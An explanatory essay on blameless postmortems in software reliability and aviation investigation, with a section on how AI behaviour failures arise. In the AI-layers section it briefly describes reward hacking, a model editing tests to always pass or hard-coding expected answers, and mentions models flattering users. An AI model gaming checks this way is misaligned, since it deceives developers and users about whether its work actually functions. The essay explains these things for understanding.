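# Blameless postmortems for AI model failures: methods from software reliability and aviation, and how AI developers apply them

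## What a blameless postmortem is and how Google runs one

A postmortem is a written account of a failure, its effects, its causes and what the organization will change. In a blameless postmortem, the authors assume that the people involved acted reasonably given what they knew, and ask why those actions made sense at the time. Software companies write postmortems after outages, and took the idea from medicine and aviation, where mistakes can be fatal. AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI now publish something similar when a model flatters users, performs worse than before or acts outside its instructions.

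The reason for leaving out blame is mostly practical. The engineer who ran the wrong command usually knows the most about how the failure happened, and also has the most to lose by describing it. An engineer who expects a reprimand will leave things out. The investigators then miss the conditions that led to the mistake, and because those conditions stay in place, someone else eventually makes the same mistake.

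John Allspaw, an engineering executive at the online marketplace Etsy, made this argument for software teams in a 2012 essay, later reposted on the blog Kitchen Soap as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. He describes a cycle that begins when managers punish or shame an engineer for contributing to an incident. Trust falls, and engineers keep quiet about what they do and see. Managers then know less about how people really do the work, engineers know less about hidden faults in the system, and errors become more likely, which starts the cycle again. To break it, Allspaw wants engineers to be able to say, without fear of punishment, what they did and when, what effects they observed, what they expected and assumed, and the order in which they thought events were happening.

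Allspaw also appears to have coined the term. In a comment on The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?*, a reader who is evidently Allspaw takes credit for the phrase "blameless postmortem" and notes that Google's book on the subject cites the 2012 essay.

### Google's procedure

Google made blameless postmortems routine for its site reliability engineers, who keep its large services running. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of the 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*, describes the steps. A chapter with the same title in the 2018 *Site Reliability Workbook* adds a case involving Google's own server racks.

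The procedure starts before anything has failed. Each team decides which events will oblige it to write a postmortem, and such a condition is a trigger. Common triggers at Google are:

- downtime or degraded service that users can see, beyond some threshold
- any loss of data
- an emergency intervention by the engineer on call, such as rolling back a release or rerouting traffic
- a repair that takes longer than some limit
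- a failure of monitoring, which usually means that a person had to find the problem by hand

Anyone with a stake in an event may also ask for a postmortem. Google wants the criteria set in advance so that everyone knows when a postmortem is due. This also prevents people who have just dealt with an incident from deciding that it was too small to write up. In Google's podcast episode *Postmortems with Ayelet Sachto*, Sachto, a Google engineer, adds near misses to the list, such as a faulty release that the team withdrew before it had much effect on customers.

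The team then fills in a template. Google's *Example Postmortem*, an appendix to the 2016 book, shows a completed one for a Shakespeare search engine that went down for 66 minutes on October 21, 2015. The incident is evidently invented, since the story begins with a lost sonnet in the glove compartment of a DeLorean, but Google's engineers use the same form.

Much of the document depends on the timeline. At 14:51 news breaks of a newly discovered sonnet. By 14:53 traffic has risen 88-fold because a post on an online forum has sent readers to the search engine, which does not yet contain the poem. Servers begin to fail at 14:54, and a minute later the monitoring system pages the engineer on call, who declares an incident at 15:01 and names a colleague to command the response. At 15:18 another engineer finds the fault in the server logs. The team has the outage under control at 15:36, and service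 is back to normal at 16:00. Sachto asks for every stage because the gaps between them show how long each part of the response took. Here, detection took one minute, finding the fault took another 23, and the repair took the remaining 42.

The next item is impact, meaning the effect on users and revenue. The Shakespeare team reports an estimated 1.21 billion lost queries and no lost revenue. Google prefers an informed estimate to no figure, reasoning that a team that cannot measure a problem cannot know it has fixed it.

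The template then asks for "root causes." A better term is contributing causes, the conditions that made a failure possible or more likely, since most failures have several. The Shakespeare outage has two. The search software had a leak: whenever someone searched for a word that appeared nowhere in Shakespeare, the server failed to release a file descriptor, one of a limited number of handles that a program needs to open files and connections. In normal times such searches were too rare for anyone to notice. The new sonnet contained a word that Shakespeare had never used before, and this was the word that everyone typed in. Servers ran out of descriptors and crashed, their share of the load moved to the servers still standing, and those crashed too. The leak alone had done no visible harm, and the surge might have done much less without it. (Google also uses the word "trigger" for the event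 that sets a failure off, in this case the surge in traffic. That is a different sense from the trigger that obliges a team to write.)

Three short lists follow. Under what went well, the team notes that monitoring raised the alarm quickly and that the updated texts reached all the clusters fast. Under what went badly, it says that it was out of practice with cascading failures and had exceeded the service's error budget, the amount of failure allowed, by several orders of magnitude. The third list covers luck. Someone on a mailing list of Shakespeare enthusiasts happened to have a copy of the sonnet, and the logs happened to contain traces that pointed to the leak. Recording luck is useful because a response that depended on it may fail next time. Sachto recommends turning each lucky break into a change, such as adding an alert if a developer caught a fault only because she was looking at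 a dashboard at the time. The Shakespeare example doesn't fully follow this advice, because none of its listed changes would help the team obtain a missing text next time.

That list has nine action items, which are the specific changes the team commits to making. Each has a type, an owner and a status, and most of those still open have a bug tracker number. Three are done: fixing the leak, deploying the corrected software and adding instructions for cascading failures to the team's playbook. The other six include tests to make sure that servers properly handle queries that can crash them, and a freeze of about a month on changes to the service.

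The timeline shows how the postmortem handles a human mistake. At 15:21, two named engineers decide how much capacity to add. At 15:33, the servers they hoped to save start failing again, and the 15:34 entry records the discovery of an "order-of-magnitude error in whiteboard calculations." That entry names nobody, and no action item tells anyone to be more careful with calculations. A reader could probably work out who made the error, but the error is in the record, which is the purpose of the procedure.

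A draft then goes to a group of senior engineers, who check whether the team kept the key data, assessed the impact completely, analyzed the causes deeply enough, set sensible priorities in the action plan, and shared the outcome with the people affected. Google writes that "an unreviewed postmortem might as well never have existed." After review, the document goes to the wider engineering organization and into a searchable repository, which by 2018 held thousands of postmortems dating back to 2009. Teams also read old postmortems together in clubs, and new engineers re-enact them in an exercise called Wheel of Misfortune. Sachto thinks many organizations write decent postmortems but fail to share them outside the team. Before joining Google, she prevented an outage because another team had circulated its account of a problem in a system she did not own.

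### Blaming and blameless sentences

The workbook's case shows why the difference in wording matters. Google's engineers were retiring a rack of servers with automated software, which erased the disks before a later step failed. They ran the process again to find out why. The list of machines to erase was now empty because the first run had erased them all, but a bug made the software treat an empty list as "no filter." Within minutes, it erased the disks of every server of that kind worldwide. Users noticed little more than a slight delay, but reinstalling the machines took two days.

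Google compares a bad postmortem of this outage with the good one its engineers wrote. The bad one blames the outage solely on one engineer, refers to "careless ignorance" and proposes only one preventive measure, to "make humans less error-prone." The good one describes what went wrong rather than who did it, and its action items include preventing any single operation from affecting servers across different classes. The good postmortem is better mainly because an engineer can make that change and check that it works, whereas nobody can check whether humans have become less error-prone.

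In another example from Google, an engineer missed a training session, did not know how to run a command and so prolonged an outage. In the original version, a colleague demands to know why the engineer's manager has not made sure the whole team completes the course. The manager can only reply with a defense. In the rewritten version, the colleague notes that the missed training would have shortened the outage, suggests that people complete it before they go on call, and adds that the team should not rely so heavily on training, since people forget it under pressure. The rewrite still mentions the missed session, but treats it as a fact about how the team prepares people for duty, which the team can improve.

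The pair of example sentences in the 2016 book works less well. In the blaming version, an engineer says angrily that the whole backend needs rewriting and threatens to do it alone if paged once more. In the blameless version, the engineer cheerfully proposes the same rewrite and mentions that the maintenance manual is long and hard to learn. Apart from the mention of the manual, only the tone differs, and a team could adopt that tone without learning why the backend keeps breaking.

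### Hindsight bias and how a decision looked at the time

Knowing the outcome of a failure tends to make it seem more predictable than it was. This is called hindsight bias, and it can affect even investigators who want to be fair. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by giving people accounts of past events, telling some of them the outcome, and asking everyone how likely each possible outcome had been. People who knew the outcome rated it as more likely than the others did, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

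FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat that experiment and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, a fairly large effect for psychology. According to *Complexity in simulation-based education*, a review counted more than 800 articles on hindsight bias, and researchers have measured the effect across age groups, cultures and fields from medical diagnosis to election forecasting. The bias is very probably real, even if the original design does not always produce it.

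A related bias, outcome bias, matters as much for postmortems. People judge the same decision more harshly when it ends badly. *Investigators are human too* (Lea, Budworth and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 212 people, who were members of the public, healthcare staff or patient-safety experts. Each participant read about three hospital incidents, with the findings of an investigation. The events and contributing causes stayed the same, but the researchers varied whether the patient came to little or no harm, suffered severe harm or died. On a five-point scale, average ratings of staff responsibility rose modestly, from 2.99 for little or no harm to 3.25 for death. The share of healthcare staff who chose at least one punitive recommendation doubled, from 12.7% when the patient came to little or no harm to 25.4% when the patient died. Among the 41 experts, the number rose from six to ten.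 That is too few people to support much on its own, but across the whole analysis expertise reduced the bias without removing it. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, participants rated the incidents as highly avoidable, at about 4 out of 5, whatever the outcome.

*Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* reports a larger difference in an experiment with doctors. In June 2023, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors at Erasmus Medical Center each reviewed six written cases. Each case had two versions that differed only in the last sentence, which gave the patient's outcome. Supervisors rated the trainees' reasoning 6.26 out of 10 on average when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. A score of 5 or below meant insufficient performance, so a bad outcome alone lowered the average score most of the way to a failing grade.

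Incident reviewers already know that the outcome was bad, because nobody convenes a review for a risky decision that turned out fine. PagerDuty's *The Blameless Postmortem*, a guide from a company that sells incident-response software, recommends starting the timeline before the incident and working forward, instead of backward from the repair. The investigator then sees each choice with the information that was available when somebody made it, and can ask the question Allspaw thinks essential, which is why the action made sense to the person at the time. Allspaw reasons that if it had not made sense, the person would not have done it.

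Etsy (2016), a post introducing a guide for debriefing facilitators, describes one of the company's own debriefings. An engineer, whom the post calls Phil, had caused a nine-minute outage by deploying faulty code. When asked what happened, Phil said he must not have been paying attention, and apologized. The group was relieved and ready to write down "engineer error." Instead, the facilitator asked Phil to show everyone what he had seen in the minutes before the deployment. Phil put the page of test results on the screen. A colleague read it as eight failed tests, but Phil insisted the number was zero. When he enlarged the text, it was an eight. The page used small italic type with slashes through the zeros, and most people in the room, including the facilitator, had also misread the number as zero.

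Phil's confession was sincere, but it was wrong, or at least left out the part that anyone could fix. If the meeting had stopped there, the page would have kept misleading people. Etsy concludes that a debriefing is for learning first and fixing second, because people who come looking for a fix tend to have already decided what happened.

The same question applies to a team's decisions. *The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2026) reviews an incident in which Google Maps displayed "(balance)" after the names of some American cities, a leftover from a US Census dataset. The team in charge of imports had not updated its checking policy to catch errors confined to particular places. Earlier datasets had been uniform, the team had never before imported Census data with city information, and its members believed that the existing policy would catch any problem, so their decision looks like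 an oversight only in hindsight.

### Whether the practice improves reliability

In the 2016 chapter, Google credits its investment in postmortems with fewer outages and a better experience for users, but gives no figures. The workbook has one piece of concrete evidence. Three years after the mass erasure of disks, a similar fault took a number of the same kind of servers out of service. The changes from the first postmortem did not prevent this second incident, but Google reports that they "dramatically reduced" how far and how fast the damage spread. This is plausible, and it is how postmortems are supposed to work, but it is a single case that Google chose and described without numbers.

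The largest body of data is Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, an appendix to the workbook that draws on a sample of thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017. New software releases triggered 37% of the outages and configuration changes triggered 31%, so more than two thirds began with a change by Google's own engineers. Changes in user behavior triggered 9% and hardware 2%. The underlying causes recorded in the postmortems were most often software (41%), failures in the development process (20%) and complex system behavior (17%).

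These figures are useful for deciding where to focus effort. For example, they suggest that a slower and more careful release process would improve reliability more than better hardware would. They do not show whether writing postmortems reduces outages. Testing that would require comparing teams that write them with similar teams that do not, or comparing a team's outage rate before and after it starts writing them, and the appendix has neither comparison. The categories also come from the people who filled in the templates, so a cause that was hard to express in the template would be undercounted.

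Two other Google engineers, Falzone and Treynor Sloss, write in *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (2024) that failures have become rarer over 25 years even as the company's services have grown. They credit a set of methods that includes reliability targets, gradual rollouts and the isolation of faults, so their account doesn't show how much postmortems contributed. They also write that a team that learns only from past failures may be no better prepared for a failure that has never happened, and that it has fewer failures to learn from as it gets better at preventing them.

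Barroso is harsher, and calls traditional root cause analysis inadequate for learning from complex software incidents because it often yields only fixes for an incident's immediate causes. The original postmortem of the Maps incident, for example, recommended fixes such as flagging special characters in city names. Google's reference work, *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026), has also moved in this direction, with a chapter on major outages in which no single component fails.

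The evidence that blameless postmortems reduce outages is fairly weak. The psychological part of the argument has the best support, since experiments show that people who know about a bad outcome judge others more harshly and are more willing to punish them. But the evidence that avoiding blame leads to fewer outages comes from practitioners' experience and single cases. That may be reason enough to adopt a practice that takes little effort, but it is far from proof, and writing postmortems does not by itself show that a company has become safer.

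### The accountability objection

The usual complaint about blamelessness comes from managers, who object that nothing happens to the person whose mistake harmed customers. Google describes a case that a skeptic could see as rewarding an engineer for causing an outage. The engineer's release took down a critical service for four minutes despite thorough testing. The engineer rolled it back at once, and received two small cash bonuses from colleagues and applause from an audience of thousands, including the company's founders.

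In the *Kitchen Soap* essay, Allspaw anticipates the complaint that blameless postmortems let engineers off the hook. He writes that this depends on what the phrase means. Engineers escape punishment, but they must explain the failure in full and help prevent the next one, which they are better qualified to do than anyone else in the company. In Allspaw's experience, they do this willingly. *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made* describes how Etsy's staff would write to colleagues, unprompted, to explain a mistake so that others could avoid it. Doing this is a fuller form of accountability than accepting a reprimand and saying as little as possible.

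This is a good answer for honest mistakes, which are probably most of them, but it does less for carelessness. Allspaw's premise that every action made sense to the person who took it is close to true by definition, and it applies to reckless engineers as well as unlucky ones. Google asks authors to assume that everyone had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had, which gives investigators no reason to check whether that is true. Allspaw places the blameless postmortem inside a just culture, which protects people from punishment for honest mistakes but not for recklessness or deliberate harm, and he relies on the people closest to the work to say which behavior is acceptable.

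The Friday Deploy proposes using the investigation to determine whether the fault lies with a person or the system. If an engineer bypassed three separate warnings before a destructive command, but every example in the documentation includes the option that suppresses those warnings, the fault lies mainly with the documentation. Many people making the same mistake also points to a problem with the system, whereas repeated incidents caused by one person point to a problem with that person. On this view, a thorough inquiry without blame gives better grounds for holding someone to account than a quick verdict would. However, its findings can then be used against somebody, and engineers who realize this may become guarded again. Software companies have no settled answer to this problem.

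Another criticism is that the word "blameless" only hides blame. The Friday Deploy describes teams that stop the discussion whenever a colleague's mistake comes up, because they think a blameless culture forbids talking about it. Others list "human error" as the cause and promise to be more careful, which still blames a person without naming them. Google gives the example of a vice president who acknowledges the rule, calls the meeting a safe space and then insists that "someone must have known beforehand" that the plan was bad. An engineer redirects the conversation by asking whether there were warning signs and why the team might have dismissed them.

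Defenders mostly concede the point. Sachto says that blamelessness is harder than following a checklist or using approved terms. PagerDuty offers "blame-aware" as an alternative label, because it thinks people will feel the urge to blame and do better to notice it and work past it. "Blame-aware" seems more accurate, since a postmortem can contain no accusations even when everyone at the company knows whom the managers blame. Outside readers of a published postmortem would have trouble telling whether that had happened.

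### The layers of an AI system

The Shakespeare outage was easy to notice because the servers returned errors. But an AI system can fail while every server runs normally, by giving answers that are servile, careless, or contrary to its instructions. In a behavior failure like this, the system runs, but its outputs or actions are not what its developer intended. Knowing which parts of the system shape its behavior helps in investigating such a failure.

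The deepest layer comes from pretraining. The developer starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training software feeds it an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next fragment of a word. The model learns language, facts and a good deal of reasoning this way, along with any bad habits common in the text. At this stage it can continue a document but is an unreliable assistant.

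Reinforcement learning is one of the main methods developers use to make a model useful. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number (the reward), and the training software adjusts the weights to make attempts similar to the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from human raters, a second model that imitates the raters, or an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the model can learn to agree. The developer saves versions of the model during training, called checkpoints, and eventually releases one.

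The next two layers don't change the model's weights. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer gives the model before the user's own, and changing one sentence of it can alter the model's manner for every user at once. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A language model by itself only produces text, so when it outputs a request to run a command or open a file, the harness does so and returns the result. If the harness drops part of the earlier conversation, the model responds as though that part never happened, and it looks forgetful or stupid to the user.

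Finally, the weights run on specialized chips, which calculate how probable each possible next fragment of text is, and serving software picks one. A fault in the chips or the serving software can make a good model produce bad output. It may affect only some users, because a company may serve one model on several kinds of chip. Anthropic published a postmortem about such faults in September 2025. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that its code examples illustrate a bug specific to TPUs, which are chips Google designs for machine learning.

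The layers also interact. An instruction in the system prompt may be harmless with one checkpoint but cause trouble with the next, because the newer model takes instructions more literally. So more than one layer may have contributed to a failure, much as the Shakespeare outage required both the resource leak and the surge in traffic.

Reward hacking is a cause of behavior failures that has no close counterpart in ordinary outages. It means earning a high score in training or testing in a way the designers did not intend. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever its code passes a set of tests. The model can earn the reward by writing correct code, but also by editing the tests so that they always pass, or by writing a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected answers. The training software strengthens whatever behavior produced the reward, based only on the score,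 so a shortcut that works a few times in training can become a habit, and the model may keep the habit when it works for real users. In such a case the training worked as designed, but the score did not quite match what the designers wanted.

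## How aviation separates investigation from punishment

Google's engineers can be candid in a postmortem because their managers have agreed not to punish them for it. This is only a custom, and a new vice president or a very expensive outage could end it. Aviation depends less on managers' goodwill because a treaty and national laws govern who investigates a crash and what a court may do with the findings. Under published rules, a pilot who promptly reports an honest mistake can also avoid a penalty. Governments built much of this system after fatal accidents, and it still fails at times, as it did before the January 2025 collision near Washington, the deadliest American air accident since 2001.

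### Investigators who cannot punish

Paragraph 3.1 of Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, makes preventing accidents the sole objective of an investigation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the annex. SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022) quotes the paragraph: "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." Countries also write this rule into their own law. A British order, for example, repeats it almost word for word under the heading *Purpose of the investigation of accidents and incidents*.

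Annex 13 allows proceedings to apportion blame, but ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires them to be separate from the safety investigation. A prosecutor can therefore open a case about the same crash. Annex 13 also restricts the release of investigators' records, such as cockpit recordings and witness statements, although a country's authorities may release them if they decide that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations.

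The main argument for separation is that it gives investigators access to evidence. *Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety*, an article in *Air and Space Law*, credits investigators' independence and no-blame purpose with letting them see crucial evidence. Allspaw makes the same argument about engineers, while this one concerns manufacturers and governments.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents. Its chairwoman described it to Congress as an independent agency that establishes the facts and probable cause of every civil aviation accident (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). The board doesn't write aviation rules, and it can't fine an airline or ground a pilot. Those powers belong to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which also runs air traffic control. If the FAA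 investigated crashes alone, it would often be judging its own rules and staff.

The tradeoff for this independence is that the NTSB can only make recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation must respond to them in writing within 90 days but may reject them. After two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska in 2019, the board asked the FAA to require air-tour aircraft to carry equipment that shows pilots the positions other aircraft broadcast. In November 2024, as Homendy recounts, the FAA replied that its existing requirements were adequate. The Washington collision happened two months later. The proposed rule would not have covered the airliner involved, but an NTSB simulation showed that a system of this kind could have warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact. The warning they received came about 20 seconds before impact and didn't indicate where to look.

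The board also relies on the companies it investigates. Under its party system, it admits organizations whose products or employees were involved in an accident, such as the airline and the engine maker, and their specialists join NTSB-led fact-finding groups. The parties can propose conclusions, but the NTSB writes the analysis and decides the probable cause. The rules bar lawyers and insurers. The party system gives a small agency help from the people who know the aircraft best, but it also admits companies that may face lawsuits over the crash and leaves out many of the people who might sue them. AOPA's *The Impact of NTSB Reports in Civil Litigation*, by a lawyer writing for an association of pilots, complains that manufacturers get access and are routinely able to comment, while pilots and their families rarely become parties and seldom see the evidence until the investigation is over.

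Section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil suit for damages arising from a matter the report mentions. A manufacturer can therefore help investigators find a defect without the board's conclusion being used as evidence against it in such a suit.

It is less clear how far the ban extends to plain facts. CSH Law's *What Information From an NTSB Report Is Admissible Evidence in Court* concludes that courts admit at most the factual portions of a report, and never the probable cause. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a stricter decision. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech*, a federal court in Washington state excluded an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's statement that drew on it, despite the argument that factual information was admissible.

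Defendants have used the statute to try to keep NTSB reports out of court. After a United Airlines jet crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989, the plaintiffs wanted to use the NTSB report to support their injury claims and their demand for punitive damages. *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 1991) records that United and General Electric, which made the engines, asked the judge to exclude it. Victims can still sue, but they have to prove the cause again with their own experts. Whether that tradeoff is fair depends on how much the companies would hide without the statute, which is hard to know.

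Section 1154(b) is also narrow. It covers civil suits for damages and doesn't mention criminal trials. It applies only to the board's reports, so it doesn't protect a company's own published account of a failure, whether in an engine or an AI model.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

Investigating crashes is a slow way to learn because a crash has to happen first. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport in cloud when it hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the crew had misunderstood an air traffic control clearance and descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that altitude applied.

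Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach at the same place. They narrowly missed the mountaintop and landed safely. Their airline told its own pilots about the incident, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

The FAA wanted to collect such stories and circulate them quickly. But pilots would be confessing to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to receive the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976, with FAA funding.

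FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the current circular, invites pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers and anyone else to report actual or potential safety problems to NASA. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing with the White House budget office, explains how the agency protects the people who report. Analysts remove everything that could directly or indirectly identify the reporter, and staff can then retrieve the report only by a number that nobody can trace to a person. FAA's earlier *Advisory Circular 00-46D* gave 72 hours as the normal time for this process. The reporter keeps a dated confirmation as proof of filing.

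This proof matters because the FAA may learn of the mistake in some other way, for instance from a controller. It can then still find that the pilot broke a rule. But in the circular's wording, as Rotor & Wing International quotes it, "neither a civil penalty nor certificate suspension will be imposed." The conditions, most of which Shackelford's *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program* sets out, are:

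- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of competence or qualification.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in an enforcement case during the past five years.
- The person filed within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

A separate regulation stops the FAA from using the report itself in an enforcement case. Filing has almost no downside for a pilot reporting an ordinary slip, though the flight-training site Angle of Attack goes further in *FAR Decoded* and tells pilots there is none. The program excludes accidents and crimes, and NASA passes on reports about them with the reporter's name attached.

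These terms are more exact than anything in Google's postmortem chapters. A pilot can work out before filing whether the protection applies, without having to guess how a manager will react. The waiver also gives the pilot a self-interested reason to report, which is probably more dependable than public spirit.

NASA says it usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million since 1976. In February 2026 it received fewer, 8,846, including 4,695 from airline and air-taxi pilots and 266 from controllers, and staff sent out 36 alerts about specific hazards. Most reports now come through airlines instead of directly from the person involved. In the 2025 filing, NASA expected about 126,000 reports a year at the upper end, with airlines forwarding some 107,000 of them from their own reporting programs. Processing them looks cheap, at about $3 million a year.

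The number of ASRS reports is much less informative than the narratives in them. NASA doesn't verify the reports (*ASRS Database Online*), and filing is voluntary. A rise in reports might mean more danger, or only that an airline has made its form easier to use. Problems that nobody notices also go unreported.

The Army's records from the Washington area illustrate this last problem. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report on the 2025 accident, gives data on 523 earlier helicopter flights along the stretch of river where the aircraft collided. On 260 of them, the helicopter flew above the published altitude limit at some point. Yet the Army's near-miss system contained only 24 events from October 2019 to February 2025, and none were from near the airport. Army pilots may have been reluctant to report, but some probably didn't know they were too high.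 The NTSB found that the Army had failed to make its pilots aware of how far off their altimeters could be.

### Just culture and who draws the line

The conditions of the ASRS waiver are one version of just culture, which excuses honest mistakes but not recklessness. The psychologist James Reason's 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* gives the best-known account of the idea. It describes a just culture as an atmosphere of trust in which people willingly provide safety information and know where the line is between acceptable and unacceptable behavior. Reason opposed a blanket amnesty because workers who see reckless colleagues go unpunished will stop believing in the system.

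Reason proposed a series of questions to locate the line. Did the person intend the action, and the harm? Were drugs or alcohol involved? Did the person knowingly break a procedure, and if so, was the procedure workable? He also included the substitution test, which he took from Neil Johnston, a pilot and researcher in Ireland. The investigator imagines replacing the person with a peer of similar training and experience, who sees only what the original person saw at the time. If the peer would probably have done the same, blaming the individual achieves nothing, because the next person in the job is likely to make the same mistake. Reason suggested asking actual peers whether they could be sure they would have acted differently.

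Occasionally, the test can draw on what peers actually did. A second crew also misread the approach to Dulles in 1974, and most of the people in Etsy's debriefing also misread Phil's screen. Usually, though, peers have to imagine the situation, and hindsight bias can make them overconfident about what they would have done.

The Washington collision shows another weakness of the substitution test, which can't establish whether an organization's normal practice is safe. Twice in the last two minutes, the helicopter's instructor pilot told the controller that the crew had the airliner in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye. The controller approved both times. Homendy reports that another Army instructor admitted to sometimes giving this reply before seeing the traffic, if it was far away, which FAA rules forbid. Investigators thought the accident pilot had probably picked up the same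 habit, in an airspace where everyone relied on such replies to keep traffic moving. A peer might well have done the same, so the test would tend to clear the pilot. That seems right as far as punishment goes, but the habit was still dangerous.

In *Just Culture* (2007), Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also flown airliners, argues that "negligent" is a judgment somebody makes about an act, usually after a bad outcome, and not a property of the behavior itself. Different judges draw the line between negligence and acceptable error in different places. Dekker would ask who gets to draw the line, and whether that person understands the work, rather than where it lies.

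American airlines have a fairly good way of deciding which reports to protect in their own reporting programs, which the NTSB report describes. A committee with members from management, the union and the FAA reviews each report and rejects any that involve gross negligence, crime, substance abuse or deliberate falsification. Nobody can use an accepted report as the basis for discipline. Deciding what counts as gross negligence still takes judgment, but pilots know in advance who will decide, and their union has a member on the committee.

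The FAA's general guidance is vaguer. A circular that the NTSB quotes defines just culture as "a values-centered model of shared accountability" and lists vigilance, flexibility and a code of ethics. The exception for gross negligence and intentional misconduct appears under a different heading. An employee would learn very little from this definition about whether a particular mistake was safe to admit.

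Sometimes a criminal court decides whether an error should be punished. On October 8, 2001, in thick fog at Linate Airport in Milan, a business jet took a wrong turn while taxiing and entered the runway as a Scandinavian Airlines jet was taking off. The collision killed 118 people. Italian accident investigators found that the airport had no working ground radar and that its signs and markings fell short of international standards. The business jet's crew had reported their position using a marking that the controller did not know existed. Another controller working under the same conditions could easily have lost track of the plane.

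In April 2004, three months after the investigators published their report, a Milan court convicted four people over the disaster. It sentenced the controller and the airport's director to eight years in prison, and two other senior officials to six and a half. An appeals court later cleared two of the officials. Convicting officials who left an airport without radar is easier to defend than convicting the controller who had to work there. None of this broke Annex 13, which requires only that the investigation be separate from the prosecution. But the case would have given other Italian controllers good reason to keep quiet about their mistakes, and nobody can count the reports that people don't write because of such verdicts.

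### The near misses before the 2025 Washington collision

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter flying down the Potomac River on a charted path called Route 4 hit a regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The maximum altitude on that part of the route was 200 feet, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet. But even a helicopter that kept to the limit and followed the eastern shore would have been only about 75 feet from an airplane descending to runway 33.

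The NTSB examined the actions of the controller, who had 12 aircraft to manage, and the helicopter crew, but it also traced what happened to earlier warnings.

In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. According to the NTSB report, a group of controllers from the airport's tower then formally proposed moving Route 4 east, over a highway and away from the approach to runway 33, and raised the proposal again in later years. One member remembered hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of government continuity or security. The investigators could not find any written request or reply. The FAA could not produce the annual reviews of the route chart that its rules required.

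The controllers later made a more modest request, for three "hotspots" on the chart to warn pilots where the risk of collision was higher. One was where the 2025 accident happened. The FAA's charting office declined, saying that hotspots were for marking hazards on the ground. It did adopt the boundary changes that the group proposed at the same time, which came from a study of helicopter noise.

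The FAA also had software that searched radar data for risky encounters and reported them to its staff for review. It produced 874 reports for the airport area between June 2022 and May 2025. Homendy notes that reviewers concentrated on whether anyone had broken a rule and classified none of the encounters as a near midair collision.

Many helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft were setting off collision warnings in airliners' cockpits, because there was no process for telling them. One operator changed its procedures as soon as it found out. The 1974 TWA crash exposed a similar gap, in which one airline knew about a hazard that the others did not. By 2025 the industry had many channels for collecting reports, but nobody was responsible for getting the information to everyone who could use it.

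Between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and commercial airplanes near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times. NASA's public database holds 33 reports of close calls between airplanes and helicopters there, going back to 1988. The gap between these figures is weaker evidence against voluntary reporting than it appears, because they cover different periods and use different criteria. NASA also publishes only a selection of its reports, and in many of the 15,214 encounters the pilots were probably keeping clear of each other by sight, as the rules allowed.

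A fairer comparison uses only the closest encounters, within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Radar data show 85 of them in those 39 months, or about 26 a year. Airline pilots filed about 18 reports a year of close calls with helicopters through their companies' programs. The reports may not cover the same events, but the rates are similar. On this evidence, pilots were reporting reasonably well, and the larger failure was in how other people handled the reports.

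Hindsight bias is a risk here too, since old reports look like warnings after 67 deaths. Some of the data from before the accident suggested no unusual danger. According to the NTSB's report, airliners near Reagan National received urgent collision-avoidance instructions at a rate of 13.9 per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7, which put the airport 114th out of 257. The FAA's monitoring combined all traffic, so the average hid a problem specific to helicopters. The best evidence that the danger was foreseeable is that controllers identified the location and proposed a remedy years before the accident.

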